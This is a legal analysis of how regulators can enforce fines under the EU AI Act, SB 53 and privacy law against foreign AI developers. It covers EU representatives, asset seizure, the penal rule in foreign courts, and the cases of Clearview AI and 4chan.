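The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's privacy regulators, said in draft guidelines in November 2018 that regulators could fine or take other action against a representative in the same way as against the company. The final version, published a year later, was narrower. It allows regulators to address a fine on the company to its representative, but the representative is directly liable only for its own duties, which are to keep records of how the company processes data and to give regulators the information they demand.

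Addressing a fine to the representative helps the regulator show that the company received the decision, which matters if the regulator later asks a foreign court for help. This does not make the representative pay the fine, but the board's position is still tougher on representatives than Article 54, because it would hold a data protection representative liable for failing to provide information.

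An English court considered the broader view in *Rondon v LexisNexis* (2021). Baldo Sansó Rondon objected to a profile of himself in a database that banks and other businesses used to screen their customers for financial crime. World Compliance, an American company, ran the database, but Rondon sued its representative, LexisNexis Risk Solutions UK, which belonged to the same corporate group.

The judge, Mrs Justice Collins Rice, dismissed the claim. She accepted that a representative is more than a postbox, because it has its own duties towards regulators and the public. But she held that it is not liable for the company's breaches, and that lawmakers who wanted such a major form of liability would have put it in the law's operative articles rather than in one sentence of a recital.

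The ruling does not bind EU courts, and it concerned a private claim, not a regulator's fine. But its reasoning applies more strongly to the AI Act, whose recital on representatives describes a contact person and does not mention enforcement proceedings against the representative. The case also shows that a representative is not more liable merely because it belongs to the same corporate group as the company.

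A company can also ignore the duty to appoint a representative. LocateFamily.com published people's names, addresses and telephone numbers, often without their knowledge. Europeans who wanted their details removed had nobody in the EU to contact. The Dutch data protection authority fined the site €525,000 in December 2020 for failing to appoint a representative. It also ordered the site to appoint one by 18 March 2021 or pay €20,000 for every two weeks of delay, up to €120,000.

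To impose this fine, the Dutch authority only had to establish that the law required LocateFamily to have a representative and that it had none. It did not have to show that anyone's data had been misused. The Commission could bring an equally simple case against a model developer under Article 101. But a developer with nobody in the EU may also have no money there, which can make the fine very hard to collect. The fine may then serve mainly as a formal step towards restricting the product.

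### South Korea's domestic agent

South Korea has a similar requirement in its AI Basic Act, which took effect on 22 January 2026. A foreign AI company with no address or place of business in the country must appoint a domestic agent in writing if it is large enough, and report the appointment to the Ministry of Science and ICT. Under the decree that implements the law, a company is large enough if it meets any one of these tests:

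- It had total revenue of at least 1 trillion won (about $700 million) in the previous year.
- It had revenue of at least 10 billion won from AI services in the previous year.
- It had an average of at least 1 million users a day in South Korea over the last three months of that year.

These tests are based on the size of the business, with no exemption for companies whose models are open. A Chinese developer with a popular open model could therefore need an agent in South Korea but no representative in the EU. A small foreign developer that needs an EU representative may not need a South Korean agent.

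The agent submits the results of the company's safety measures to the ministry and can ask it to confirm whether a product counts as "high-impact", the Korean law's rough equivalent of "high-risk" in the AI Act. If the agent breaks the law while doing this work, the law treats the company as having broken it. The AI Act, by contrast, leaves open whether a developer is responsible for its representative's mistake.

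Korea's maximum fine for failing to appoint an agent is 30 million won, or about $20,000. The EU's maximum fine for a model provider is at least €15 million, several hundred times as much. The Korean government also promised not to impose fines for at least the first year. The fine gives a large developer little reason to appoint an agent, though it might do so anyway to stay on good terms with the government.

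South Korea's data protection law takes a stricter approach. Since October 2025, a foreign company that must appoint an agent has had to appoint its South Korean subsidiary if it has one. The government therefore deals with part of the company itself rather than an outside firm with no knowledge of its business.

### An outside agent or a subsidiary

The AI Act lets the developer choose whether to appoint an outside firm or a subsidiary as its representative. An outside firm usually has a contract, a copy of the technical documentation and a contact at the developer. Its office and bank account don't belong to the developer, so they don't increase how much of the developer's fine can be collected. A subsidiary may have customers, employees and money, and its staff can often find out what the developer knows.

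OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta all have subsidiaries in Ireland that serve European users. Any of these companies could name its Irish subsidiary as its representative for a model, but the subsidiary takes on that role only if the parent gives it a written mandate.

The public may have difficulty finding out who a developer's representative is. Article 54 requires the representative to show the AI Office its mandate on request but does not create a public register. The Commission's template for the training-data summary has a space for the representative's name, so a developer that publishes no summary can leave the public uninformed about both its representative and its training data. An EU database will include the representative's details for most high-risk systems on the Act's list of sensitive uses.

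A subsidiary could also be the provider itself, for example if an Irish subsidiary put its American parent's model on the market under its own name. The subsidiary would need no representative because it is established in the EU, and the Commission could fine it directly. A developer can make this less likely by having the parent put the model on the market and limiting the subsidiary to sales and support.

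Chinese developers differ widely in their presence in the EU. Alibaba, which develops the Qwen models, operates data centres in Germany for its cloud business. DeepSeek had no establishment in the EU when Berlin's data protection commissioner took action against its app in June 2025. If both appointed the same Viennese firm as their representative, the Commission would have the same address and the same kind of file for each. But only Alibaba would have a business in the EU whose assets the Commission might try to seize. Whether the Commission could collect a parent company's fine from a subsidiary depends on the rules for enforcing fines.

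## Where a fine can be executed: local assets and foreign courts

If a developer refuses to pay, the Commission can enforce the fine against its property anywhere in the EU without suing it first. Article 299 of the *Consolidated version of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union* makes a Commission decision that orders a company to pay money enforceable in itself. An authority in the country where the property is located checks that the decision is genuine and attaches an enforcement order. The Commission can then use that country's ordinary debt-collection procedure, much as a creditor with a court judgment could.

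The local court does not reconsider whether the developer lied. It can hear complaints about irregular enforcement, for example if bailiffs take servers that belong to another company, but only the Court of Justice can suspend enforcement of the fine itself. Under the European Commission's procedural rules, the five-year period for collecting a fine pauses while an EU or national court has enforcement on hold.

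Article 299 does not apply outside the EU. Since Brexit, it has not covered new fines in the United Kingdom, so it cannot be used to collect one from a developer's London bank account.

### What the Commission could seize

Suppose a developer in Singapore owes the Commission €15 million for false test results. The developer has €1.2 million in a Dublin bank and servers in Frankfurt that would sell for €500,000, and a German reseller owes it €2.3 million. The Commission can ask an Irish court to make the bank hand over the balance, and a German court to make the reseller pay the Commission instead of the developer. Bailiffs can seize and sell the servers. If all of this works, the Commission gets €4 million, about 27% of the fine.

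Subscription revenue is harder to seize. A consumer who pays €20 a month by card owes the developer almost nothing at any given moment, and no authority would pursue a million consumers one by one. A payment company that collects the subscription payments and transfers them to the developer each week is a better target, provided that the part of the company that owes the developer the money is in the EU.

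The Commission could also seize an EU trade mark. If the owner has no establishment in the EU, the mark counts as Spanish property under EU trade mark law, because the EU's trade mark office is in Alicante. A chatbot's name is of little use to a buyer who doesn't own the chatbot, even if the brand is famous and may be valued at more than a room of servers.

The Commission may not need a court to collect a fine if the EU owes the developer money. Its 2010 recovery rules, available from EU Monitor, require staff to deduct a debt from any money the EU owes the debtor. A developer with an EU research grant, for example, could receive less of it. If the debtor misses the deadline in a formal demand, staff must move to enforcement.

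Offices, data centres and customers are harder to move out of the EU than bank balances, which a developer can transfer in minutes. The developer will also know from the preliminary findings that a fine may be coming. The Commission's procedural rules let it order interim measures in urgent cases, but these are for risks such as serious damage to health, and the rules do not mention freezing money.

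### When a subsidiary's money is within reach

The Irish subsidiaries of the large American developers have customers and bank accounts, but under Article 299 the Commission can collect a fine only from a company named in its decision. Whether the Commission can name a subsidiary depends on how far the courts extend ideas from competition law.

Because competition law treats a corporate group as one undertaking, the Commission can fine a parent for its subsidiary's cartel. In *Akzo Nobel* (2009), the Court of Justice confirmed the presumption that a parent controls a subsidiary it wholly owns. An AI case would usually need to hold the subsidiary liable for the parent's conduct, because the American parent gives the false answer and the Irish subsidiary has the European bank account. In *Sumal* (2021), the Court let a Spanish truck buyer seek damages from Daimler's Spanish subsidiary over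 a cartel for which the Commission had fined the parent. The subsidiary had to belong to the same economic unit as the parent, and its business had to have a specific link to the infringement.

An Irish company that sells subscriptions to the model would seem to have such a link. But *Sumal* was a private damages claim under competition law, and Article 101 of the AI Act allows fines on "providers", which the Act defines as particular persons or bodies. The Digital Omnibus uses the broader concept of an undertaking elsewhere. Rijo quotes the Commission's description of its new powers over AI systems, which cover models and systems from providers "forming part of the same undertaking". A court could infer that lawmakers knew how to refer to a group and chose not to in Article 101. The Commission would therefore have a stronger case if it could show that the subsidiary was itself a provider.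 It would also have to send the subsidiary separate preliminary findings.

The Commission can also pursue the parent's own property in Ireland, which includes its shares in the Irish subsidiary and any debts the subsidiary owes it. If the subsidiary collects €200 million a year from European customers and owes €150 million of that to its parent in licence fees, the Commission can ask an Irish court to redirect those payments until they cover the fine. The group could reroute future fees through another company, though a court might treat this as an attempt to cheat a creditor. For a developer structured this way, the collectible share could be 100% even if the subsidiary is not liable.

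### Appeals and bank guarantees

The EU's *Financial Regulation* lets a developer that challenges a fine either pay it provisionally or lodge a financial guarantee that the Commission's accounting officer accepts. The guarantee is typically a bank's promise to pay the fine and the interest on demand. The bank charges a fee, but the developer can use its money while the General Court, and possibly the Court of Justice after it, consider the case, which can take several years.

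For the Singapore developer, a guarantee would raise the share of the fine that the Commission could collect from 27% to 100%, because the Commission could claim the full €15 million from the bank if the appeal failed. The developer may therefore prefer to appeal without paying or providing a guarantee. The court would still hear its case, but the Commission could enforce against the €4 million in the meantime. The developer could ask the court to suspend the fine, but the EU courts require proof of urgency and seldom accept financial loss alone as sufficient.

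### Fines by national authorities

A fine that a Dutch authority imposes under Article 99 is a national fine, so the authority cannot use Article 299 to collect it from a bank account in Dublin. It cannot use the EU's general rules on recognising court judgments either, because they exclude administrative matters.

An EU law from 2005 lets member states send certain financial penalties to each other for collection. It covers an administrative fine only if the company could have had its case tried by a court with jurisdiction "in particular in criminal matters". In Germany, the ordinary criminal courts hear challenges to most regulatory fines, so a German fine for a false answer would probably qualify. Fines from countries that send such challenges to administrative courts are less certain to qualify, though in *Baláž* (2013) the Court of Justice accepted an Austrian administrative tribunal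 that gave defendants the safeguards of a criminal trial. The country that collects a fine normally keeps the money, so the authority that investigated has little financial reason to request collection.

Under a 2019 directive, a national competition authority can ask its counterpart in another country to collect a fine if the company does not have enough assets in the first authority's country. The AI Act has no equivalent provision.

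The Digital Omnibus narrowed the gap by moving many AI systems from national authorities to the AI Office. Because the Act treats the Office as the Commission, a fine for a false reply about ChatGPT should be enforceable under Article 299. Under artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 75c*, such fines go to the EU budget. National authorities still supervise most systems that one company builds on another's model. They also remain responsible for some systems that would otherwise have moved to the AI Office, including certain ones used by courts, police and banks.

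### The penal rule

To collect the other €11 million from the Singapore developer, the Commission would need help from a court outside the EU. Most courts would refuse because of the penal rule. Its best-known statement is Chief Justice John Marshall's, in the US Supreme Court's 1825 decision in *The Antelope*: "The Courts of no country execute the penal laws of another." The case concerned more than 200 captive Africans on a slave ship that an American patrol vessel had captured off Florida in 1820. Spain and Portugal claimed them as their subjects' property.

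Marshall did not explain how to recognise a penal law, but the US Supreme Court later did in *Huntington v. Attrill* (1892). A New York law made corporate officers liable for all of a company's debts if they signed a false certificate about its share capital. Huntington, a creditor, won a judgment against Attrill under this law and tried to collect in Maryland. The Maryland courts refused because they held that the law punished wrongdoing.

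The Supreme Court disagreed with Maryland. It asked whether the law's purpose was to punish an offence against the public or to give a private remedy to someone the offence had injured. Under New York's law, an officer could owe far more than the lie had cost anyone, but the money went to creditors, so the judgment was not penal in this sense. The court also held that the name a legislature gives a law doesn't settle whether a judgment under it is penal, and that the court asked to enforce the judgment decides this for itself. Attrill had property in Canada too, and the Privy Council in London, then Canada's highest court of appeal, reached the same result.

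The usual justification for the rule is that a penalty is part of one government's policy, and a court in another country that collects it helps enforce a policy its own legislature never adopted. A court could instead examine each foreign law and enforce only the ones it approved of, but its refusals might embarrass its own government. The rule's obvious drawback is that a company can break a country's law from a distance and keep its money. Every country faces this problem when its own fines go unpaid abroad, but a court that began collecting foreign fines on its own initiative would have no assurance that foreign courts would reciprocate.

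### Article 101 and SB 53 under the *Huntington* test

A fine under Article 101 is very clearly a penalty, since it depends on intent or negligence. Under the text published by the European Commission, the fine must be "effective, proportionate and dissuasive", and none of it compensates anyone harmed by the false answer. The EU's data protection law uses the same three adjectives, and *Privacy across borders*, published by IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, relies on them to conclude that fines under that law are penal. European privacy regulators have faced the problem of collecting such fines abroad in the case of Clearview AI, an American facial-recognition company.

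California calls the payment under SB 53 a "civil penalty" and seeks it in a civil lawsuit, but under *Huntington* the name is irrelevant. Only the attorney general can sue, and the amount depends on the severity of the violation, whether or not anyone lost money. If California won $1 million from a Chinese developer over a false claim about bioweapons, a court in Singapore or London would very probably treat the judgment as penal.

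Legislators could write a law on false statements that passes the test. If California let business customers recover losses caused by relying on a false safety report, a customer's judgment would resemble Huntington's and could be easier to enforce outside California. But many false statements about AI safety cause no provable loss, even when they seriously mislead a regulator, so such a law would miss the lies that false-information penalties exist to punish.

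### Foreign fines in American courts

Many American states have adopted a uniform act that requires their courts to recognise most foreign money judgments. The act does not apply to a judgment to the extent that it is a fine or other penalty. California's version excludes fines, other penalties and taxes (Public.Law, *Code of Civil Procedure section 1715*).

The uniform act covers only court judgments, so it does not cover a Commission decision. If the developer appealed and the General Court upheld the fine, the Commission would have a court ruling, but the act would still not apply because it excludes fines.

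The act sets only a minimum, so judges may go further and enforce a foreign fine out of comity, meaning respect for another country's courts. In California, fines appear to be unenforceable even on this basis. A state appeals court said in 1968 that a penal judgment was not enforceable there "as a matter of comity". Federal courts have assumed much the same. In 2000 a French court ordered Yahoo to stop French users from reaching Nazi memorabilia on its auction site, or pay 100,000 francs a day. When the dispute reached a federal appeals court in California in 2006, several judges thought it very unlikely that any American court would enforce the penalty.

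The outcome changes when the money goes to a private party. In 2016 the same appeals court held that a French order for a San Francisco art publisher to pay €2 million was not a penalty. The order punished disobedience, as the sanction threatened against Yahoo would have, but the publisher owed the money to a private person whose copyright it had violated. The California Courts of Appeal (2014) also revived a claim by 18 people to enforce a Mexican judgment. A trial judge had dismissed the claim at the outset, treating the judgment as a penalty.

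A foreign regulator can sometimes benefit from this distinction. The British Columbia Securities Commission found that Michael Lathigee had fraudulently raised 21.7 million Canadian dollars from 698 investors. It ordered him to give up that sum and pay an additional C$15 million penalty. Lathigee moved to Nevada without paying. According to FindLaw's *Lathigee v. British Columbia Securities Commission*, the regulator asked Nevada's courts for the C$21.7 million but did not try to collect the penalty.

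Lathigee objected that the US Supreme Court had treated such payments to the American securities regulator as penalties. Nevada's Supreme Court rejected this argument in 2020 because the earlier case was about a time limit for lawsuits, and because British Columbia's law required the regulator to offer the money to the defrauded investors. It enforced the order and said it would have done so anyway out of comity, partly because Canadian courts had enforced similar American orders. The BCSC later noted that many other states have the same law.

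Article 101 gives the Commission no comparable power to recover money for victims. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, is better placed to do so, and his suit against OpenAI asks the company to give up any profits from its alleged misconduct. In a similar case against a foreign developer, a court abroad would be much more likely to enforce an order to repay misled customers than a civil penalty.

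### A California penalty in other states

The US Constitution requires each state to give "full faith and credit" to other states' judgments, so someone who wins a contract suit in California can collect in Nevada. Whether this requirement covers civil penalties is unsettled.

Oakland sued a company in California over an illegal billboard and won about $479,000, made up of $124,000 in civil penalties, $263,000 in profits from the billboard, and costs and legal fees. The company had left California for Nevada, where Oakland seized its bank accounts and rental income. The company objected more than a year later, and in *City of Oakland v. Desert Outdoor Advertising, Inc.* (2011) the Nevada Supreme Court sided with it by four votes to three. The court held that *Huntington*'s exception for penal judgments applies between states, and that the billboard law punished a public wrong.

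In that decision, the court refused Oakland the profits as well as the penalties. Nine years later, when it allowed British Columbia to collect, it pointed out that Oakland would have kept the money. So, at least in Nevada, an order is not enforceable just because it takes a wrongdoer's profits, and it helps a great deal if the law directs the money to victims.

Three dissenting judges in the Oakland case argued that *Huntington*'s remarks about penal judgments between states were not binding, because the Supreme Court in that case ordered Maryland to enforce the judgment. They also cited a leading summary of American law, which says that the Supreme Court has never squarely decided the question and that any right to refuse enforcement is narrow. In 1975, a New York court reasoned that a state should enforce another state's civil fine because the uniform act for judgments between states,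 unlike the one for judgments from other countries, has no exception for penalties.

California's attorney general would therefore have a poor chance of enforcing an SB 53 judgment in Nevada and a better one in New York. This hardly matters for OpenAI and Anthropic, which have plenty of property in California, but it could matter for a foreign developer whose only American asset is, say, a data centre in Nevada. Congress could settle the question by statute, because the Constitution lets it decide what effect one state's judgments have in another.

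### England, the Hague convention and China

Under the penal rule, English courts do not enforce foreign fines, and the statute under which they register judgments from certain countries excludes any "fine or other penalty". The rule can also bar a civil judgment if its purpose is penal. In *United States v Inkley* (1989), an Englishman charged with fraud in Florida had signed a bail bond for $48,000, travelled to Britain and never returned. The United States obtained a civil judgment for the money, but the Court of Appeal refused to enforce it because the bond's purpose was to make a defendant face a criminal trial.

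As in Nevada, a regulator has a better chance when it collects money for victims. In *SEC v Manterfield* (2009), the Court of Appeal upheld an order freezing a man's English assets to help the American securities regulator, which wanted to return the proceeds of an alleged fraud to investors. Singapore and Hong Kong inherited the English rule, so the Commission could expect much the same result there.

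The Hague Judgments Convention of 2019, which has applied between the EU and the United Kingdom since July 2025, obliges courts to recognise many foreign judgments in "civil or commercial matters", but excludes revenue, customs and administrative matters. A ministry that wins a contract dispute can use the convention, but it does not cover a fine for misleading a regulator, because only a public authority can impose one. The United States signed the convention in 2022, but even if it becomes a party, the Commission will not be able to use the convention to collect a fine from money held in a Californian bank.

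A Chinese court can recognise a foreign judgment under a treaty or on the basis of reciprocity, meaning that the other country's courts would do the same for Chinese judgments. It must refuse if recognition would violate the basic principles of Chinese law or harm the country's sovereignty, security or public interest. Several EU members, including France, Italy and Spain, have judgment treaties with China, but these cover civil and commercial cases.

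Guidance from China's Supreme People's Court tells judges to refuse to enforce the part of a foreign damages award that clearly exceeds the victim's actual loss, even when the award goes to a private person. A Commission fine compensates no loss, so Chinese courts would have even less reason to enforce it. China also has laws that could block cooperation with foreign enforcement, but its courts would not need them to reject the fine.

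### Agreements that change the rule

The penal rule is a default that governments can agree to depart from. Australia and New Zealand did so in a treaty signed in 2008, which took effect in October 2013. An Australian regulator that wins a civil penalty at home can register the judgment in a New Zealand court, which then enforces it as if it were a local one. New Zealand's regulators can do the same in Australia. The arrangement also covers criminal fines under regulatory laws that the two governments have listed.

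The debtor cannot reargue the case in the second country. Its main defence is that enforcement would be contrary to public policy there, which is hard to show between two countries with similar laws and a long record of trusting each other's courts. That similarity also helps explain why the treaty was possible, so the treaty is limited evidence of what, say, the EU and China could agree.

Governments with less in common cooperate on tax, even though courts traditionally refused to collect foreign taxes for much the same reasons they refused to enforce foreign fines. Under a multilateral tax convention from 1988, a country that receives a request must collect another country's tax claim as though it were its own. Tax claims include related administrative fines, so the convention already provides for collecting one kind of regulatory fine abroad. But countries may opt out of collecting, and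 the United States and China have done so.

The United States collects taxes for a few countries under bilateral treaties. Under its treaty with Canada, however, neither country has to collect from a company organised under its own laws, so the United States need not make an American corporation pay its Canadian taxes. A treaty on AI penalties with the same exception would be nearly useless to the Commission, because the developers with the most assets beyond its reach are American corporations based in the United States.

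EU privacy regulators have been trying to solve the same problem. *Report on extraterritorial enforcement of GDPR* (2024), published by the EDPB, which brings these regulators together, mainly examines how they could legally collect fines in the United States. The EDPB also published Kastlová's *Report on international data protection enforcement cooperation* (2026), a study of how enforcement authorities cooperate.

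### What a clause for AI penalties would need

An agreement on AI penalties would have to state that courts must enforce the listed penalties even though they are penal, and cover each country's own companies. It would also have to cover decisions by regulators, not just courts, because the Commission fines developers itself. In return, the developer's home state could insist that the developer had received notice, had a chance to respond and could appeal to an independent court, all of which the EU's procedure already provides.

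Penalties for false information would be a sensible place to start cross-border enforcement. Countries disagree about how much risk an AI model may pose, but nearly all of them punish companies that lie to regulators. The United States makes it a crime to lie to its own federal agencies. An American court that collected a fine for a false reply to the Commission would not have to endorse the rest of the AI Act.

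The agreement would be easier to reach if it left out public statements. An American court might see a fine for an executive's remarks in an interview as a threat to free speech, and refuse to enforce it on grounds of public policy. A fine for a false written answer to a regulator's written question raises fewer such difficulties. The EU would lose little from the exclusion, because Article 101 probably doesn't cover interviews anyway, but California would lose help enforcing much of what SB 53 bans.

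American law would also have to change, because recognition of foreign judgments is mostly governed by state law. A treaty or federal statute could override California's section 1715. California could also amend the section itself, but a developer might then argue, as the insurers did in *Garamendi*, that the state was interfering in foreign policy.

The parties would also have to decide who keeps the money. If the home state had to collect the fine and send all of it to Brussels, its officials would have little reason to hurry. The 2005 EU law solves this by letting the collecting state keep the fine, and an AI agreement could split it. The agreement should also prevent double payment where a developer has given the same false figure to the Commission and to California, for instance by deducting what it has paid one from what it owes the other.

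## Fines paid, delayed and ignored

There is no agreement yet on collecting AI penalties, so a developer deciding whether to pay a fine would probably look at what other foreign technology companies have done. Companies with large businesses in Europe have usually appealed, and paid if they lost. Clearview AI and the message board 4chan, which say they have no presence in the places that fined them, have refused to pay.

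### Ireland's uncollected billions

Many large American platforms run their European business from Ireland, so the Irish Data Protection Commission imposes some of the EU's biggest privacy fines. Between 2020 and 2025 these fines came to €4.04 billion. The regulator has collected about €20 million of that, or 0.5%, according to Foxe's *Data Protection Commission owed over €4 billion in fines*.

| Year of the fines | Imposed | Collected | Share collected |
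|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | €785,000 | €75,000 | 10% |
| 2021 | €225 million | €800,000 | 0.4% |
| 2022 | Just over €1 billion | €17 million | 1.7% |
| 2023 | €1.55 billion | €815,000 | 0.05% |
| 2024 | €652 million | €582,500 | 0.09% |
| 2025 | More than €530 million | €125,000 | 0.02% |

Most of the unpaid money is for fines under appeal. Under Irish law, the regulator can't collect a fine until a court confirms it, and an appeal delays that confirmation. The regulator told Foxe that most of the cases were under appeal, that many of them depended on a WhatsApp case at the EU's Court of Justice, and that it considered none of the fines uncollectable. The last claim is plausible because the companies that owe nearly all the money have Irish subsidiaries with offices, staff and revenue.

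The €17 million collected for 2022 is probably a single payment by Meta, which was fined exactly that amount that March. If so, Meta paid a fine too small to be worth fighting and contested the larger ones.

By September 2026, total fines had risen to about €4.5 billion, but the amount paid was still barely €20 million, according to The Irish Times' *Why it may take years for Google to pay* (2026). Google's latest Irish fine is €403 million for its processing of users' location data. Google challenged the fine in November, according to The Irish Times' *Google challenges €403m fine over processing of user location data* (2026).

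TikTok's case is further along. In June 2026 Ireland's High Court upheld the company's €530 million fine over access to European data from China, but told the regulator to reconsider the order suspending the transfers (Stanciuc's *Irish court tells regulator to reconsider TikTok’s China data-transfer ban* (2026)). TikTok evidently had not paid by late September, because the Irish total would otherwise have been far higher.

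### Paying the Commission during an appeal

A company that appeals a European Commission fine is supposed to pay provisionally or provide a guarantee, so the Commission doesn't have to wait for the courts in the same way.

In *Bliver EU’s milliardbøder til techgiganterne nogensinde betalt?*, written for the Danish fact-checking site TjekDet, Gregersen (2026) followed up four of the Commission's large technology fines. The Commission said that companies had paid two and that the courts had not yet upheld the other two. One of the paid fines was imposed on Google in 2017 for favouring its own shopping service in search results. Google lost in the General Court in 2021 and in the Court of Justice in September 2024, more than seven years after the fine.

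That fine was €2.42 billion, about 3% of the 2016 revenue of Google's parent company, Alphabet. So at least one large American company has paid a fine that was about the same share of its revenue as the maximum for a false answer under Article 101 of the AI Act.

Appeals can also succeed. Intel paid a €1.06 billion competition fine in 2009 and got the money back in 2022, when the General Court annulled the fine. Intel then claimed several hundred million euros in interest from the Commission.

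The social media company X is a harder test because its owner, Elon Musk, publicly rejected the Commission's authority. When the Commission fined X €120 million in December 2025, Musk and Republican politicians called the fine an attack on free speech. X appealed in February 2026. *X pays €120m fine to Europe over Digital Services Act violation* (TechCentral.ie, 2026) reports that a Commission spokesman confirmed in March, as X's deadline expired, that the company had paid. The article also says that X took "one of two options", payment or a guarantee, so X may have provided a guarantee instead. Either way, the Commission should get the money if X loses its appeal. Alaphilippe (2026) complained in *The DSA Showed Teeth Against X* that the Commission was reluctant to call this a win.

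X also relabelled its paid blue checkmarks "premium" instead of "verified". In July the Commission accepted X's plan to give researchers better access to data. X has six months to carry out the plan, subject to an independent audit, while its appeal continues (AFP's *EU accepts X's plan to fix digital content violations* (2026)).

In September the US Justice Department applied to support X in the General Court. *EU vows to defend its stand against X* (Cook and Chan, 2026) reports that a department official said the Commission was trying to reach American companies "not present or operating within its jurisdiction". That description would fit Clearview much better than X, which has an Irish subsidiary and millions of European users.

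Gregersen also lists three large Commission fines from 2026: €890 million for Google, €550 million for AliExpress and €200 million for Temu. AliExpress and Temu are Chinese-owned shopping platforms with many European customers, so whether they pay will be better evidence of how Chinese AI developers would respond to a fine than anything Google or X has done.

### What a delay is worth

Suppose a company owes €100 million but can put off paying for seven years, about as long as Google's shopping case took. If it can earn 5% a year on the money and owes no interest on the fine, the delay reduces the real cost to about €71 million. The company might also win its appeal.

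A model developer would gain little by delaying payment of a fine under Article 101. A provisional payment removes the advantage of delay, and the interest and bank fee that come with a guarantee remove most of it. Delaying payment of a national authority's fine under Article 99 could be worth more, depending on whether that country's law suspends payment during an appeal and charges interest.

Even a secured fine may deter less if the final ruling takes seven years. By then, the developer will have released many successors to the model it lied about, and the executives who approved the false answer may have left.

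Appealing a fine is very different from refusing to pay it. A company that appeals accepts that a court will decide whether it owes the money, and if the appeal fails, the regulator can take any assets the company has in the fining state. Clearview did not pay its Dutch fine, and it lost its right to appeal by not objecting within the time allowed.

### Clearview AI

Clearview, an American company, has copied billions of photographs from social media and other websites. It turns the faces into a searchable database and sells searches, mainly to the police. European regulators found that it had no legal basis for processing Europeans' biometric data and ordered it to delete the data.

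| Regulator | Penalty | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Italy | €20 million (2022) | No known payment |
| Greece | €20 million (2022) | No known payment |
| France | €20 million (2022), plus €5.2 million for non-compliance (2023) | No known payment |
| Netherlands | €30.5 million (2024) | No known payment |
| United Kingdom | £7.5 million (2022) | Under appeal |

The four EU countries' penalties total €95.7 million. The Dutch regulator also threatened Clearview with up to €5.1 million more if it continued the violations. Solomon's *How A Shady US AI Company Dodged Fines and Defied Regulators* (2025), a joint investigation with the Italian newsroom IrpiMedia, put the total at roughly €100 million and found that Clearview had paid nothing by April 2025. None of the four regulators appears to have announced a payment since.

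Clearview's chief legal officer, Jack Mulcaire, responded to the Dutch fine by saying that the company had no place of business or customers in the Netherlands or the EU, and did nothing else that would make it subject to the GDPR. This legal argument is doubtful, because the GDPR expressly covers some companies with no establishment in the EU, including those that monitor the behaviour of people there. But Clearview does seem to have nothing in Europe to seize, as his statement implies.

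The company claims that EU regulators have no authority over it, but it told Hamburg's data protection authority that it had deleted certain data. Solomon points out that the two are hard to reconcile.

A daily penalty does little to a company that is already ignoring the main fine, as the French case against Clearview shows. Clearview did not respond to a formal notice from the French regulator, CNIL, in 2021, and skipped its hearing the next year. In October 2022 CNIL fined it €20 million and gave it two months to delete the data of people in France, after which it would owe €100,000 a day. Clearview sent no proof that it had complied, so in 2023 CNIL charged it for 52 days, adding €5.2 million to a debt that CNIL already could not collect. Clearview's founder, Hoan Ton-That, had said that the company could not delete French residents' data because a photograph doesn't show who is French.

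The Greek and Italian regulators have struggled even to deliver their decisions. Clearview never appointed a representative in the EU, although the GDPR required it to. Greece sent its notice through the foreign ministry to the Greek consulate in New York, where Clearview lists its legal address. Nobody from the company came to receive it, according to a consular document from September 2024, more than two years after the fine. The Greek regulator told Solomon that it could not register the fine for collection because Clearview has no economic activity in Europe. One official said the authority had never expected to be paid and had chosen the maximum fine to "name and shame" the company.

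Italy also tried to go through its New York consulate, without success. In 2024 Italy's state lawyers advised the regulator to hire an American law firm. In spring 2025 Guido Scorza, one of the regulator's commissioners, said he was working with the US Federal Trade Commission to notify Clearview officially. He suggested that an American judge could then order the company to cooperate, according to Biometric Update's *Italian regulator holds out hopes to collect fine from Clearview AI*.

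That seems optimistic, because even after official notice an American court could use the penal rule to refuse to collect the fine. The Federal Trade Commission can pass on a document without taking a view on whether Clearview owes the money. Scorza also complained that there was no international convention to rely on, which is the more basic problem.

Clearview has been more cooperative where courts can reach its property. In March 2025 a federal judge in Chicago approved its settlement of an American class action over its use of people's faces. The company was short of cash, so the settlement gave the people in its database a 23% stake, worth an estimated $52 million. At that valuation, the whole company was worth about $225 million, and the EU fines came to nearly half of that. Even if an American court had agreed to enforce all of them, Clearview might have been unable to pay.

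Regulators have therefore looked for others to penalise. The Dutch authority has warned organisations in the Netherlands that they could face penalties for using Clearview, and has considered whether Clearview's directors are personally liable.

### Clearview in the British courts

Clearview ignored the EU regulators but has fought its British fine for years. In 2022 the Information Commissioner, who enforces UK data protection law, fined the company £7.5 million and ordered it to delete its data on people in the UK. In 2023 a tribunal held that the Commissioner had no jurisdiction to do either. Clearview's customers were foreign police and security agencies, and the tribunal thought their work fell outside UK data protection law.

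The Upper Tribunal partly reversed this on 6 October 2025, and Clearview took the case to the Court of Appeal, which heard it over three days in October 2026. Rijo (2026), in *Clearview AI faces Court of Appeal test of 7.5m pound UK fine*, sets out the three issues:

- whether Clearview itself monitors the behaviour of people in the UK
- whether its processing relates to monitoring by its customers
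- whether working for foreign governments takes that processing outside the law

Clearview says that facial recognition is not monitoring, and that an order to delete data could end its business (Burt, 2026, *Clearview AI spars with UK ICO over facial recognition as monitoring*). The charity Privacy International, which is supporting the Commissioner, argues that only governments can claim government immunity. It adds that if the court decides Clearview does its own monitoring, the company must lose, regardless of what its customers do.

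These rulings have been about jurisdiction, so even if the Commissioner wins, Clearview may still be able to contest the fine itself. The Commissioner would then have to collect from a company in New York, and would meet the same obstacles as the regulators in Athens and Rome. Clearview may have chosen to litigate anyway because the British law derives from the GDPR and the court is interpreting both. A ruling in Clearview's favour would not bind anyone in the EU, but the company could cite it there.

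An AI developer that sells subscriptions in France would find Clearview's jurisdictional argument harder to use, because it can't plausibly claim to have no customers there.

### Ofcom and 4chan

The 4chan dispute began with requests for information, as a case under the AI Act might. In 2025, Ofcom used Britain's Online Safety Act to ask the American message board for its assessment of the risk from illegal content and for its worldwide revenue. *4chan fined $26K for refusing to assess risks* (Belanger, 2025) reports that 4chan answered neither request. TikTok, by contrast, had given Ofcom a figure for its British revenue.

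On 13 October 2025 Ofcom fined 4chan £20,000 plus £100 a day for up to 60 days, for a maximum of £26,000. That is small even for a modest website. Preston Byrne, 4chan's lawyer, said it would pay "when pigs fly" (Clarke (2025), in *Messageboard 4chan refuses to pay fine over 'free speech'*).

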